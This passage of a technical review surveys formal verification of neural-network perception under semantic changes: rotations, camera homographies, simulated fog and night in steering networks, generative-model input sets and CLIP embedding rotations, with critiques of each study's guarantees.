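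Rotations do not add up exactly either. Turning an image by 15° twice gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30° once, because each turn interpolates again. TSS therefore rotates the image to many closely spaced angles and uses ordinary pixel noise to certify a Euclidean ball around each result. It then proves that every rotation between two neighbouring angles falls inside one of the balls. Norm balls are adequate here because they only have to cover the small differences between images rotated to neighbouring angles.

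With this method, Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of ImageNet test images as correctly classified under every rotation of up to 30° in either direction. None of the bound-propagation results above involves images of that size. But the guarantee holds only at a stated confidence level, and it applies only to the classifier that votes over noisy copies of the image.

### Moving the camera

Rotating a photograph in its own plane corresponds to a camera that rolls around its line of sight. When a camera turns sideways or moves, nearer parts of the scene grow and straight edges converge. Durand and colleagues extend DeepG's approach to such changes for flat surfaces such as traffic signs and runways. Two views of the same plane differ by a homography, a map that a 3 × 3 matrix describes:

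H = K(R − t nᵀ/d)K⁻¹.

K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R and t are the camera's rotation and translation, and n and d give the plane's orientation and distance. To map a pixel at (u, v), one multiplies H by (u, v, 1) and divides the first two entries of the result by the third. The division accounts for depth and isn't needed for ordinary rotation or scaling of a picture.

The formula gives each pixel's lookup point directly from the camera's position, so interpolation and bounding work as before. But the divisor can now reach zero, where the pixel's value may jump and its rate of change has no limit. Durand and colleagues found that for sideways turns this happens only beyond 72°, far outside the ranges they verify. If the camera turns without moving, t is zero and the formula no longer depends on the plane, so the result holds for scenes of any shape.

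They applied the method to networks from the verification competition, with 100 images per dataset. For sideways turns of up to 5°, they certified 25% of the MNIST images and 7% of the CIFAR-10 images. For rolls of up to 5°, which are plain rotations, they certified 61% and 69%. They certified no images for the traffic-sign networks under any camera motion, although many of those queries ran out of time. For a separate network that detects whether a runway is visible, the output stayed the same on 16% of images for movements of up to 10 centimetres, and on 1% for rotations of up to 1°.

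A failed proof does not by itself show that a camera movement fools the network, because the bounds also include images that no camera position produces. Durand and colleagues call these results practical vulnerabilities, but confirming one would require rendering the image at the suspected camera position and running the network on it. They also gave the verifier each range whole instead of splitting it into smaller ones. On MNIST, the certified share fell from 76% for turns of up to 1° to zero for turns of up to 10°, and results with plain rotation suggest that splitting would recover part of the loss.

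Assuming a flat scene also limits coverage. The formula moves everything as if it lay in the same plane as the sign, but when a camera moves past a sign, the background shifts by a different amount than the sign does, and objects behind the sign come into view.

### Steering through fog, night and low sun

Weather has no formula as exact as a homography. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, avoid the need for one by taking images from CARLA, an open driving simulator. At each position p along a road, the simulator renders the view once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun, from exactly the same camera pose. The input set consists of all blends of the two images:

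x_p(s) = x_p(clear) + s (x_p(condition) − x_p(clear)), with s from 0 to 1.

Each pixel changes linearly with s, so there is no curve to enclose. By definition, the set also contains every blend of its images. In proofs about rotation, such blends are double exposures that lie outside the set of rotated images and obstruct the proof.

The networks turn a camera image into a steering angle, while a separate controller keeps the car at 20 miles per hour. Ghalan and colleagues trained four networks, two for a highway and two for an arterial road with tighter corners. One network in each pair was trained only on clear images, and the other also on images with fog, night and low sun. To keep verification feasible, the researchers used small networks trained to imitate a larger one. The highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs. The arterial road required larger images, and its networks have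 50,944 and 101,888 ReLUs.

A bound on the steering angle means little without a limit to compare it with. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.16 metres, so a centred car can drift 0.67 metres before it crosses a line. If the steering is off by a constant angle Δδ for T seconds, a simple model of the car gives a sideways drift of

y = v²T²Δδ / (2L),

where v is the speed and L = 3.005 metres is the distance between the axles. Setting y to 0.67 metres and T to 1.85 seconds gives a tolerance of 0.0120 of the full steering range, or about 0.84°.

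The constant T represents how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. Ghalan and colleagues calibrated T to the steering bias at which highway laps began to fail, then used the same value for the arterial road.

The verification uses one pose from every eighth control step, about one every 14 metres. At each pose, it divides the range of s into 16 sub-intervals, and CROWN bounds the steering angle on each. Subtracting the steering angle for the clear image gives the deviation that the condition causes. The worst deviation at each pose, averaged over all poses, must stay within the tolerance. With only four sub-intervals, the bound for one case was 1.07 times the tolerance, too loose for a proof. An earlier criterion used the single worst frame instead of the average and rejected networks that drove cleanly.

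Because s may differ from pose to pose, the bound covers every way of varying the condition along the road. Ten strengths at each of the arterial road's 133 poses make 10¹³³ combinations. The deviation at one pose does not depend on the strength at any other, so the worst combination has the worst strength at each pose, and finding it takes 1,330 runs of the network. Ghalan and colleagues call the combinations impossible to drive and impossible to sample. They are right about driving, but sampling every combination is unnecessary. The bound's advantage over sampling is that it also covers the strengths between the ten.

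### How the verdicts compare with the drives

Every highway verdict matched the result of driving in the simulator. The verifier certified the clear-trained network in fog but not at night or in low sun, and the car stayed in its lane only in fog. The verifier certified the other network in all three conditions, and the car stayed in its lane in all of them. Two further certificates, for clear conditions, are true by definition because a clear image does not deviate from itself.

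This agreement is partly built in, since the criterion and the value of T both came from the same highway drives. However, it does not depend on choosing T precisely, because the highway verdicts stay the same when T varies by a factor of 1.7, which changes the tolerance by a factor of almost three.

The arterial road provides the more independent test:

| Network | Condition | Largest drift when driven | Verifier |
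|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained | Fog | Left the lane | Refused |
| Clear-trained | Night | Left the lane | Refused |
| Clear-trained | Low sun | Left the lane | Refused |
| Mixed-trained | Fog | 0.59 m | Refused |
| Mixed-trained | Night | 0.30 m | Refused |
| Mixed-trained | Low sun | 0.67 m | Certified |

Ghalan and colleagues found that the clear-trained network's worst case can lie between the two rendered images. In full fog (s = 1), the average deviation is 0.69 times the tolerance, so the network would have passed a check of that image alone. At s = 0.41, the deviation reaches 1.01 times the tolerance. In low sun, it is 0.37 times the tolerance at full strength and 1.87 times at s = 0.60. These results are the study's best evidence for verifying a whole range instead of its endpoints.

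The car left its lane in the fully rendered conditions, even though the average deviation there was within the tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues also attribute this to the intermediate values, but that does not follow, because those values come from images the car never encountered. At full strength, the criterion gave the wrong answer for both conditions, and the refusals matched the drives because of the intermediate images. The criterion may have been wrong because averaging over the road hides a large error on one bend, or because the verifier only receives images from the captured poses, while a drifting car soon has a different view.

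The fog result is also sensitive to T. Reducing T from 1.85 to 1.83 seconds would bring the fog value of 1.01 below the limit. The low-sun value of 1.87 is much further above the limit.

The two refusals to certify the mixed-trained network have a different cause. Its average deviation stays within the tolerance when fog or darkness has the same strength along the whole road, but can reach 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night when the strength varies from pose to pose. Ghalan and colleagues found specific sequences of strengths that produce these values, so the refusals did not result from loose bounds, and no sound verifier could have certified the network over this set.

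Whether the refusals are reasonable depends on the condition. Real fog can be patchy, but it rarely goes from nothing to full density and back within a few car lengths. Darkness at night does not vary this way from one 14-metre stretch to the next. For a uniform condition, one could average the existing bounds over the road separately for each of the 16 sub-intervals, then take the worst average. That would cover every uniform strength without running the verifier again.

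The certified case came closer to failure than the refused ones. In low sun the mixed-trained network used nearly all of the available 0.67 metres, while at night it stayed within 0.30. The verification measures only how far a condition moves the steering from its value in clear weather, so it ignores errors that the network already makes in clear weather. A certificate therefore proves only a bound on steering angles at a list of poses. Whether the car stays in its lane also depends on the calibrated model of the car.

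### Whether a blend covers "all lighting conditions"

The blend for s = 0.5 is a half-transparent picture of fog over a clear picture, which is not the same as fog of half the density. The standard fog formula mixes an object's colour with the fog's colour, and the object's share is e^(−βD), where β is the fog's density and D is the object's distance. Suppose full fog leaves 90% of a nearby kerb's colour and 1% of a distant car's. At half density, the shares are the square roots of these, about 95% and 10%. The blend also gives 95% for the kerb but gives 50.5% for the car, so the car stays plainly visible when it should have almost vanished.

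No single value of s can match fog of half density across the whole image, because s would have to be about 0.51 at the kerb and 0.91 at the car.

The mismatch is greater for lighting. Halfway between noon and night, the blend shows a dim sunlit road with headlights at half strength. Shadows lengthen and move at dusk, but in the blend they fade in place. Despite its name, the low-sun condition includes no glare or long shadows across the lane, because the surrounding terrain puts the whole road in shadow at the chosen sun angle.

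Ghalan and colleagues tried the standard fog formula, whose single parameter has a physical meaning. It reproduced CARLA's fog in the road area with an R² of 0.848, accounting for about 85% of the variation in pixel values. They rejected it because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's. Formulas for night failed in the same way. Similarity between images therefore does not guarantee that a network will respond to them alike.

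This is the right test, but the blends have been shown to pass it only at the ends of the range, where they are identical to the renders. The paper reports no comparison between the blend at s = 0.41 and fog that CARLA renders at an intermediate density. Until someone makes one, the worst cases at 0.41 and 0.60 are proven weaknesses on blended images but only possible weaknesses in weather. Ghalan and colleagues leave the corresponding drives to future work.

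The method could not handle rain because CARLA draws it with a random element that changes over time, which two fixed images cannot represent. Photographs of real weather were also unsuitable. The dataset considered pairs each bad-weather image with a clear one from a separate drive, so the two differ in viewpoint and traffic as well as weather. The method therefore needs a simulator, and its proofs apply to simulated fog, which may differ from real fog.

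The study verified three straight lines between pairs of rendered images at a fixed list of poses, which is a much narrower set than "all lighting conditions". Adding parameters, such as fog, sun height and cloud, would widen the set. But with 16 sub-intervals per parameter, three parameters already require 4,096 pieces at every pose, and each parameter needs a g that produces realistic intermediate images. A trained generator is one candidate.

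### Separate models for bright and dark

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) studies TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway, using a network that estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera image. Watson and colleagues use a set of images, sorted into bright and dark, instead of a rendering function. For each group, they count how often each true position and heading leads to each possible estimate. The network gets the heading right in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones.

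These frequencies replace the network in a model of the whole system. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random according to the current state and lighting, the controller responds, and the aircraft moves to a new state. The model has only 15 states plus an error state, which the aircraft enters if it strays more than 8 metres from the centreline or points more than 35° away from it. A standard program can compute the exact probability of reaching the error state in this model.

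If the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing along it, the probability of an error during two bright stretches of 20 steps each is at most 3.0%. The bound rises to 32.3% for a bright stretch followed by a dark one, and to 55.1% for two dark ones. A single model built from all the images gives a bound of 30.7%, which is far too high for two bright stretches and far too low for two dark ones.

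Watson and colleagues also bound the probability of an error when nobody knows the order of the stretches in advance. They look for a condition on the starting state that keeps the probability of an error in any one stretch below ε, and that still holds after the stretch if no error has occurred. The probability of an error in k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For TaxiNet they could prove this with ε = 0.306, which gives bounds of 52% for two stretches and 84% for five. The rule is sound, but these bounds are too high to support a decision to deploy the system.

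The method only counts the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size. It also includes the feedback that the steering study's proof leaves out, since each wrong estimate moves the aircraft and changes what the camera records next. However, the evidence it provides is weaker. The calculation treats frequencies estimated from a finite set of images as exact, so the result is not a statistical certificate with a stated confidence. The model also draws a fresh estimate at every step, although a shadow that causes an error in one frame will probably cause the same error in the next, and a run of identical errors is more dangerous than the same number of scattered ones.

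The lighting is either bright or dark, and Watson and colleagues list gradual changes as future work. A designer could add dusk as a third condition without a formula for how it looks, but would need images of it at every position and heading in the model.

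## Image sets produced by a generative model

A trained generator can supply images that nobody has photographed and that no formula describes. It is a network G that takes a short list of numbers z, the latent code, and outputs an image. To verify a network N on such images, one feeds the output of G into N and proves that

for every z in Z, N(G(z)) lies in Q,

where Z is a region of latent space and Q is again the set of acceptable outputs. The verifier treats the two networks as one. G replaces the rendering function, but it has learned from examples what its inputs do to the image. A latent code may have two entries where the image has thousands, so a verifier can afford to split their ranges finely.

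The proof establishes a property of the images that G produces. Whether a camera would record those images, or others that G never produces, is a separate question that only data can answer. (In some papers on verifiers, "latent space" instead refers to algebraic factors that the formulas for several neurons share.)

### From sampling to proof

*Verification of Neural Networks: Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models* (Fijalkow and Gupta, 2019) uses generators to define robustness without reference to particular test images. Fijalkow and Gupta trained a separate generator for each handwritten digit, using generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Global robustness, the property they define, requires that with probability at least 1 − δ over a random input code z, every code within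 ε of z produces a correctly classified image.

The condition inside the probability is an ordinary verification query on the combined network. Estimating the probability would take tens of thousands of such queries, at dozens of seconds to a few minutes each, so Fijalkow and Gupta considered full verification infeasible and sampled single codes instead. Their classifiers all scored above 99% on the MNIST test set. They scored 97.8% to 99.6% on images from GANs trained on the same kind of digits, and 92.8% to 97.7% on images from GANs trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits. Some of these errors come from the generator, since five people who looked at 100 generated digits could identify only 96 of them.

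A year later, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, obtained proofs. Their network N estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. Their generator takes the car's true distance d and its angle θ to the line as inputs, so each input has a physical meaning, and the requirement is

|N(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres.

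This specification is stronger than robustness, which only requires the estimate to stay the same. The right answer is one of the generator's inputs, so the query checks whether the estimate is correct everywhere in the region.

The networks were tiny even for 2020. The images came from a driving simulator and were reduced to 16 by 16 pixels in black and white, and the estimator had one hidden layer of 64 neurons. Serrano and colleagues divided the range of d and θ into 400 cells and gave each to dReal, a solver that can handle smooth functions as well as ReLUs. It proved the requirement in 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and left 126 undecided. This took 208 hours, with up to five cells processed at once. Serrano and colleagues accurately describe the result as correctness "modulo the learned decoder".

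### The taxiing controller

A perception error matters most when it affects what the camera records next. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) verified a whole control loop of this kind in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. A network receives images from a camera on the wing of a taxiing Cessna and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. The controller uses these estimates to set the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. They aimed to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway and ends up near its centre.

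Their generator is a conditional GAN that produces an image for a given p and θ. Two more inputs cover everything else that varies, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. They trained it on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the simplifications that made verification feasible. Katz and colleagues reduced the original images from 200 by 360 colour pixels (216,000 numbers) to 8 by 16 grey pixels (128 numbers). They also replaced the convolutional generator with a simpler network that has four hidden layers of 256 neurons and imitates the original.

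The proof divides the range of p and θ into 16,384 cells. For each cell, bound propagation with splitting finds the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the two extra inputs. The equations of motion turn this range into a list of cells that the aircraft might occupy one step later. A cell counts as unsafe if it lies off the runway or if any cell on its list is unsafe. This rule is repeated until no more cells become unsafe. An aircraft that starts in any of the remaining cells can never leave the runway.

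When the heading error is reasonably small, these safe cells span the width of the runway. In the remaining runway cells, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing away from the centre. Katz and colleagues also tracked all the states the aircraft could reach from any position on the runway with a heading error below 10°. Within 16 seconds, this set shrinks to a small region near the centreline, and the aircraft then stays there.

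The proof allows the extra inputs to take any value at each step, so it covers dashes that appear and vanish in any order. No real runway does this, but including these unrealistic sequences does not weaken the guarantee. In the steering study with blended frames, including similarly unrealistic images meant that a network could not be certified for fog and night. Here the controller could still be verified, at least on images of 128 pixels.

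### Lines through latent space

When Z is a straight line between two latent codes, a verifier can compute the set of outputs exactly with ExactLine, which Sotoudeh and Thakur introduced in 2019. A weighted sum maps a line segment to another line segment, and a ReLU bends the segment only where its input changes sign. ExactLine cuts the segment at those points so that each piece stays straight. The generator therefore maps the latent segment to a chain of segments in pixel space, and the classifier maps that chain to another chain in its output space. If linear inequalities define the acceptable outputs, the verifier only needs to check the endpoints of each piece.

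This avoids having to cover blends of two images. Linear bounds that cover a face looking left and the same face looking right must also cover their average, which has two noses. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) tried two bounding methods of this type on lines between handwritten digits in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, and neither proved anything.

Exact chains have a different weakness, since they can gain pieces at every layer. Mirman and colleagues' own method, ApproxLine, replaces some pieces with boxes. In their example, a chain passes through (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2). The ReLU sets negative coordinates to zero, which splits two of the four segments in half, making six. ApproxLine then encloses the first five, which are short and close together, in the box with opposite corners (0, 2) and (1, 4.5), and keeps only the last as a segment.

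Each piece also has a weight, the share of the original latent line it represents. The box in the example has a weight of 0.6. If every point in the box satisfies the requirement and the last segment contains a violation, at least 60% of the images on the line satisfy the requirement. This bound on the probability is proven without sampling, so it has no confidence level.

Mirman and colleagues tested ApproxLine on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled with 40 attributes such as "bald" and "young", using images of 64 by 64 pixels. The generator had 74,128 neurons and the attribute detector had 24,676, which was large for 2020. They studied lines between 100 pairs of photographs and bounded, to within 0.002, the average share of a line on which the detected attributes stay the same. This took under 30 seconds. The exact method often ran out of memory on their 12-gigabyte graphics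 card.

For one face and its mirror image, Mirman and colleagues proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stay the same all along the line. When they added a moustache, 30 attributes provably stayed the same, and "no beard" kept its original value on at least 83.522% and at most 83.528% of the line. This bound is tight, but it doesn't show whether the detector made a mistake or the generator drew some stubble along with the moustache. They accept this, and note that one can test either network by trusting the other, or test only whether the two agree.

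### Entangled directions

Entanglement means that one movement through latent space changes several things at once, such as adding stubble along with a moustache. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, raise this objection to using lines between two images in latent space. A line between two faces at different angles may change the gender as well as the angle. A line between an image and a copy rotated by 30° may pass through an image rotated by 90°. The method also needs both end images, and there may be no pair of photographs showing the same dog standing up and lying down.

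Their system, GCERT, starts from one image and moves its code in a chosen direction v, so the input set is

{G(z + tv) : t from 0 to t_max}.

To find suitable directions, GCERT computes the matrix J of rates at which each pixel changes with each entry of the latent code. It splits JᵀJ into a part that describes a few strong patterns of change and a remainder that it treats as noise. A standard factorization of the first part then gives perpendicular directions, one for each pattern. GCERT also retrains the generator so that images change gradually as the code moves. The input set is still a line, so exact methods apply. Their running time grows polynomially with the width of the network if the number of layers is fixed, while complete verification over a region can take exponential time.

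A direction can mix several meanings even if it is perpendicular to the others. If every rainy photograph in the training data has a dark sky, a single direction may both add rain and darken the sky, and no calculation on J can separate the two. A person still has to look at the images and decide that a direction means "rain". The requirement that images change gradually is also incomplete, because its definition uses a distance between meanings, and Yuan and colleagues give no formula for that distance.

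This also affects GCERT's comparison with earlier work on rotation, where it reports input sets about 60% tighter than the best previous ones. DeepG's bounds are looser because they include images that no rotation produces, but they provably include every image that the rotation formula produces. GCERT's set is exact only for the rotations that the generator produces, so it leaves out a real rotated image if the generator renders that rotation slightly differently.

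Labels are a more direct remedy. Hanspal and Lomuscio, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, train particular entries of the latent code to represent labelled changes, such as glasses or a viewing angle. They then measure the ratio of the wrong entries' response to the right entry's. Without this training, the ratio is close to 1, which means that the change is spread over many entries. Training lowers the ratio. Serrano and colleagues ran into this problem when they added a latent input for gaps in the lane marking. They had to restrict the size of the network that learned this input to stop it from also moving the car.

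### Leaving the generator out of the proof

A better generator usually has more neurons, which makes the combined network harder to verify. Hanspal and Lomuscio avoid this cost by defining the set inside the network under test. They split the classifier N into early layers f, which extract features from the image, and late layers h, which turn the features into a class. They then train an invertible network e that converts the features into a latent code, and verify that

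for every code c in Z, h(e⁻¹(c)) lies in Q.

The table shows the paper's results for a classifier with about 6,000 ReLUs that labels faces as male or female. Each of the 100 queries covers the line between a face and its mirror image. "Decoder" is the paper's term for a generator that turns codes back into images.

| Setup | Activations in the proof | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
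| Small decoder in front | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 |
| Deeper decoder in front | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 |
| ResNet-18 decoder in front | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 |
| Inverse encoder, late split | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Inverse encoder, early split | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 |

With the inverse encoder, successful proofs took 0.4 to 2.7 seconds on average. The same method proved at least 94 of 100 queries for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on traffic signs. These proofs skip the early layers, which contain most of the network, so their speed is not evidence that a verifier can handle all of ResNet-18.

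The guarantee still applies to the whole network. If the code of a photograph x lies in Z, then e⁻¹ recovers exactly the features f(x), and the proof applies to N(x). This holds for real photographs, regardless of the decoder's quality. But it is difficult to show that the codes of the intended photographs lie in Z. In a space of 32 or more dimensions, the code of a photograph of the head at an intermediate angle will almost never lie exactly on a line. Hanspal and Lomuscio measured how far the codes of objects and traffic signs at intermediate angles are from the line. Training the encoder made most of these distances small, but not zero.

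Thickening the set would solve this, but most of the proofs then fail. For boxes around a single code, the largest verified half-width was 0.01, and verification succeeded at that size for fewer than 10% of the queries. The 99 proofs in the table therefore cover a set that contains the two original photographs and very likely hardly any others.

The verifier returns each counterexample as a code, which must then be decoded into an image. After decoding, only 34% of the counterexamples for faces also changed the full classifier's prediction. A short search around each of the others always found a real counterexample.

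### Driving controllers and learned shifts

In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) returned to placing the generator in front of the network and applied this approach to full-size controllers. Their system, SEVIN, trains a variational autoencoder to compress 80-by-64-pixel greyscale images from the CARLA simulator into codes of eight numbers and to reconstruct the images from those codes. To build an input set for right turns, SEVIN collects the codes of images paired with steering to the right, drops those far from the average, and takes the smallest convex region that contains the rest. α,β-CROWN then bounds the controller's steering angle over that region.

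Two of the requirements concern the direction of steering, and the other three specify a range for the steering value, such as 0.1 to 0.4. α,β-CROWN proved all five for both controllers, NvidiaNet and a version of ResNet-18, in less than a second each. To test robustness, Parameshwaran and Wang retrained the autoencoder with brighter, darker or blurred copies of the images and repeated the queries at several strengths. α,β-CROWN proved 45 of the 50 queries. NvidiaNet failed the requirement for the range from 0.1 to 0.4 at both brightness levels and at the stronger of its two blur levels. ResNet-18 failed two requirements when brightness varied between 50% and 150%, and none under blur.

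How much these proofs establish about driving depends on how SEVIN sorts the images. Parameshwaran and Wang describe the labels as the steering of the simulator's autopilot, but their formal definition of the sets uses the output of the controller under test. Under that definition, if the controller steers left on a right-hand bend, the image goes into the set for left turns, and the mistake cannot appear as a counterexample there. The proof would still provide information about the codes in between, but it would not test whether the controller turns in the correct direction.

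Verifying the combined network verifies the controller only on reconstructed images, although Parameshwaran and Wang also state that it is equivalent to verifying the controller on the original images. They assume that replacing an image with its reconstruction changes the controller's output by at most a small amount, with a target of about 1%. If the change stayed within 1% for every image the camera might record, a requirement proved with a 1% margin would also hold for real images. Measuring the change on a dataset can support this assumption but cannot establish it for images outside the dataset.

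Brightness and blur have simple formulas, so learning them from examples is mainly a convenience. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori, Robey and colleagues (2022) train a generator to reproduce a change that is known only from data, then verify the classifier on the generator's output. Many generators use the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that verifiers bounded poorly at the time. The method starts with loose bounds on each sigmoid and tightens them only when the verifier returns a counterexample that is impossible under the actual function.

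### Images that the generator cannot produce

A GAN's generator can fool the discriminator by producing only a few kinds of image, a failure known as mode collapse. This happened when Katz and colleagues trained the plain generator directly as a GAN, and it seemed to produce only views between the dashes of the centreline. A proof based on that generator could have succeeded without covering any image of a dash.

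They noticed the problem by looking at the generated images, and measured how well each generator covered the training data. For each training image, a verifier searched the latent space for the generated image closest to it in Euclidean distance. The search is exhaustive up to a small tolerance, so a large distance means that the generator cannot closely reproduce the image. The generator that imitates the convolutional one had clearly smaller distances. In its worst case, the edge line had a slightly different angle.

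Even a small distance means that the real image lies outside the verified set. One remedy is to add a norm ball around every output and prove that

N(G(z) + η) lies in Q for every z in Z and every η with ‖η‖ ≤ r.

Suppose a proof covers every image within a distance r of a generated image. If every training image is within r of an image generated for the same state, the proof covers all the training images too. Katz and colleagues leave this combination of generated variation and noise to future work. A drawback is that the proof must also hold for images with added static. With a Euclidean radius of 1, all the pixels in a 128-pixel image can change at once by 22 of 255 brightness levels.

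Checking new images gives a bound on how much the enlarged set still misses. If 1,000 new images from the same runway all lie within r of a generated image, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.3% of such images lie outside the set. Running the controller on those 1,000 images and finding no error would give the same bound on its failure rate, without a generator or a verifier. The proof adds a guarantee for every image in the set, including rare ones and the worst possible sequence of them, which matters considerably for an aircraft that reacts to each image in turn.

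None of this helps with conditions that are missing from the data. The training images for the taxiing controller all show the same stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues list other weather and times of day as future work. Yuan and colleagues exclude unseen changes from their guarantee and suggest retraining the generator when a new change becomes a concern.

Fijalkow and Gupta checked whether results depend on the choice of generator. They trained two GANs on separate halves of a larger collection of digits, and both gave similar scores for every classifier. This suggests that chance differences in training have little effect, but both halves come from the same source and share its omissions. Training the GANs on rotated and shifted digits did change the results. One classifier scored 98.9% on images from the ordinary GANs and 92.8% on images from these GANs.

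### Artefacts and probable images

Generators also produce unintended images, such as the four digits in 100 that people could not identify. These artefacts make the input set too large, which can prevent a proof but cannot invalidate one. Katz and colleagues found artefacts at the edges of their latent space when they analyzed their first verification results. They narrowed the range of the two extra inputs from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8] and report that this barely affected the distances to the training images. This check matters because trimming a set after a failed proof could also remove real failures.

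A density model offers a more principled way to trim the image set. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) uses a flow, an invertible generator that can produce every array of pixels, each from exactly one latent code. The flow assigns low density to unlikely images, so the verifier can restrict its search to the most probable ones.

VeriFlow's layers make that region easy to describe. A typical layer divides its input into two parts, a and b, and outputs a and b + m(a), where m is a small ReLU network. Subtracting m(a) reverses the step. Such a layer shifts points without stretching or compressing space, and the other layers that VeriFlow allows stretch it by the same factor everywhere. The density of an image is therefore a constant times the density of its code. If the density of codes decreases with the norm ‖z‖₁, which adds up the sizes of all the entries, then the most probable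 images that together make up a share q of the distribution are exactly

{G(z) : ‖z‖₁ ≤ r(q)}.

The image set is again defined by a norm ball, but in latent space, where the ball's radius corresponds to a probability. A user can ask for a proof over the most typical 1% or 99% of the modelled images, and the verifier needs only linear constraints.

Abu Zaid and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits of 10 by 10 pixels, checking whether a classifier is always confident when it answers "7". The verifier's counterexample looked like static without the flow, but like a 7 when the search was restricted to the most probable 1%. In another test, they proved that classifiers with up to 15 layers recognize every image in part of the 1% region for the digit 0. Both verifiers finished within seconds. When they enlarged the region, the complete verifier Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a case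 that bound propagation had proved in 20 milliseconds.

The percentages can mislead, because a region that holds the most probable 1% of codes also includes very unusual ones. Suppose that a code has 100 entries, each drawn from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell curve, with an average size of 1. The sizes usually add up to about 100, and the most probable 1% are the codes whose sizes add up to at most about 78. These include the code with 78 in one entry and zeros elsewhere, although the largest entry in a typical code is only about 5. Training never required the flow to produce a sensible image from such a lopsided code. Abu Zaid and colleagues observed that solvers tend to pick such extreme points, and that the resulting images are often poor even within the top 1%.

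They obtained better images with a distribution of codes that keeps the sum of the sizes small in any number of dimensions, but they still call calibrating these regions an open challenge. Covering most of the distribution is also much harder than covering 1% of it. In the Laplace example, a region containing 99% of the probability has a radius of about 125, compared with 78 for 1%, so its volume is about 10²⁰ times larger.

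## Semantic directions in the embeddings of vision-language models

A generator has to learn each kind of change from example images before a verifier can use it. Vision-language models may avoid this step because they place images and text in the same space, so a user can name a change in words. The best known, CLIP, was released by OpenAI in 2021. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn an input into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers scaled to length 1. Training on captioned images raises the similarity between each image and its own caption and lowers the image's similarity to other captions. Similarity is the inner product of the two embeddings, which equals the cosine of the angle between them.

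To classify a photograph, a user writes one prompt per class, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of a samosa", and CLIP returns the class whose prompt is most similar to the image. If the similarities are 0.31 and 0.27 respectively, CLIP returns gyoza by a margin of 0.04.

### Rotating an image toward a prompt

Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, describe a change with two prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "gyoza" and "triangular gyoza". The embeddings of the two prompts span a plane. The method splits the image's embedding z into a part inside this plane, of length r, and a remainder z⊥ at right angles to it. It then rotates the part inside the plane and keeps the remainder fixed:

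z(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥.

Here e₁ is the embedding of the first prompt, and e₂ is the direction perpendicular to e₁ within the plane, on the side of the second prompt. The rotation starts at the image's angle and moves toward "triangular". The remainder is supposed to hold everything else about the photograph.

Now take two classes whose prompts have embeddings u₁ and u₂. The margin of the first class over the second is the inner product ⟨z(φ), u₁ − u₂⟩. Substituting the formula for z(φ) gives

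m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

with A = r⟨e₁, u₁ − u₂⟩, B = r⟨e₂, u₁ − u₂⟩ and C = ⟨z⊥, u₁ − u₂⟩. The first two terms combine into a single wave, R cos(φ − ψ), where R = √(A² + B²) and ψ is the angle of the point (A, B). The margin is therefore zero where cos(φ − ψ) = −C/R. Solving this equation for every pair of classes and sorting the solutions divides the range of φ into intervals on which the prediction cannot change. The answer is exact and takes no bound propagation.

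Suppose that A = 0.10, B = −0.12 and C = 0.02, and that the rotation runs from 0 to 1 radian (57°). At φ = 0, the score for gyoza is 0.12 higher than the score for samosa. Since R = 0.156 and ψ = −0.876, the margin reaches zero when cos(φ + 0.876) = −0.128, at φ = 0.82. If these are the only two classes, the model is certified to predict "gyoza" up to 0.82 and "samosa" beyond it.

For a real photograph of gyoza, Yang and colleagues found that the prediction changes to samosa 77% of the way toward "triangular" and to dumplings 63% of the way toward "soft". It stays the same all the way to "on a plate". Since an attribute like "triangular" has no fixed degree, they offer two end points for the range, either the angle of the second prompt or the angle of a reference image that shows the attribute.

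### A tolerance for misalignment

A photograph of a triangular gyoza would not have exactly the embedding z(φ), so Yang and colleagues also consider every embedding within a distance δ of the curve. Moving an embedding by δ changes the margin by at most δ‖u₁ − u₂‖, so the prediction is safe wherever the margin exceeds this tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.03, the safe range in the example ends at about 0.63 instead of 0.82. Between 0.63 and 1, the class could be either one.

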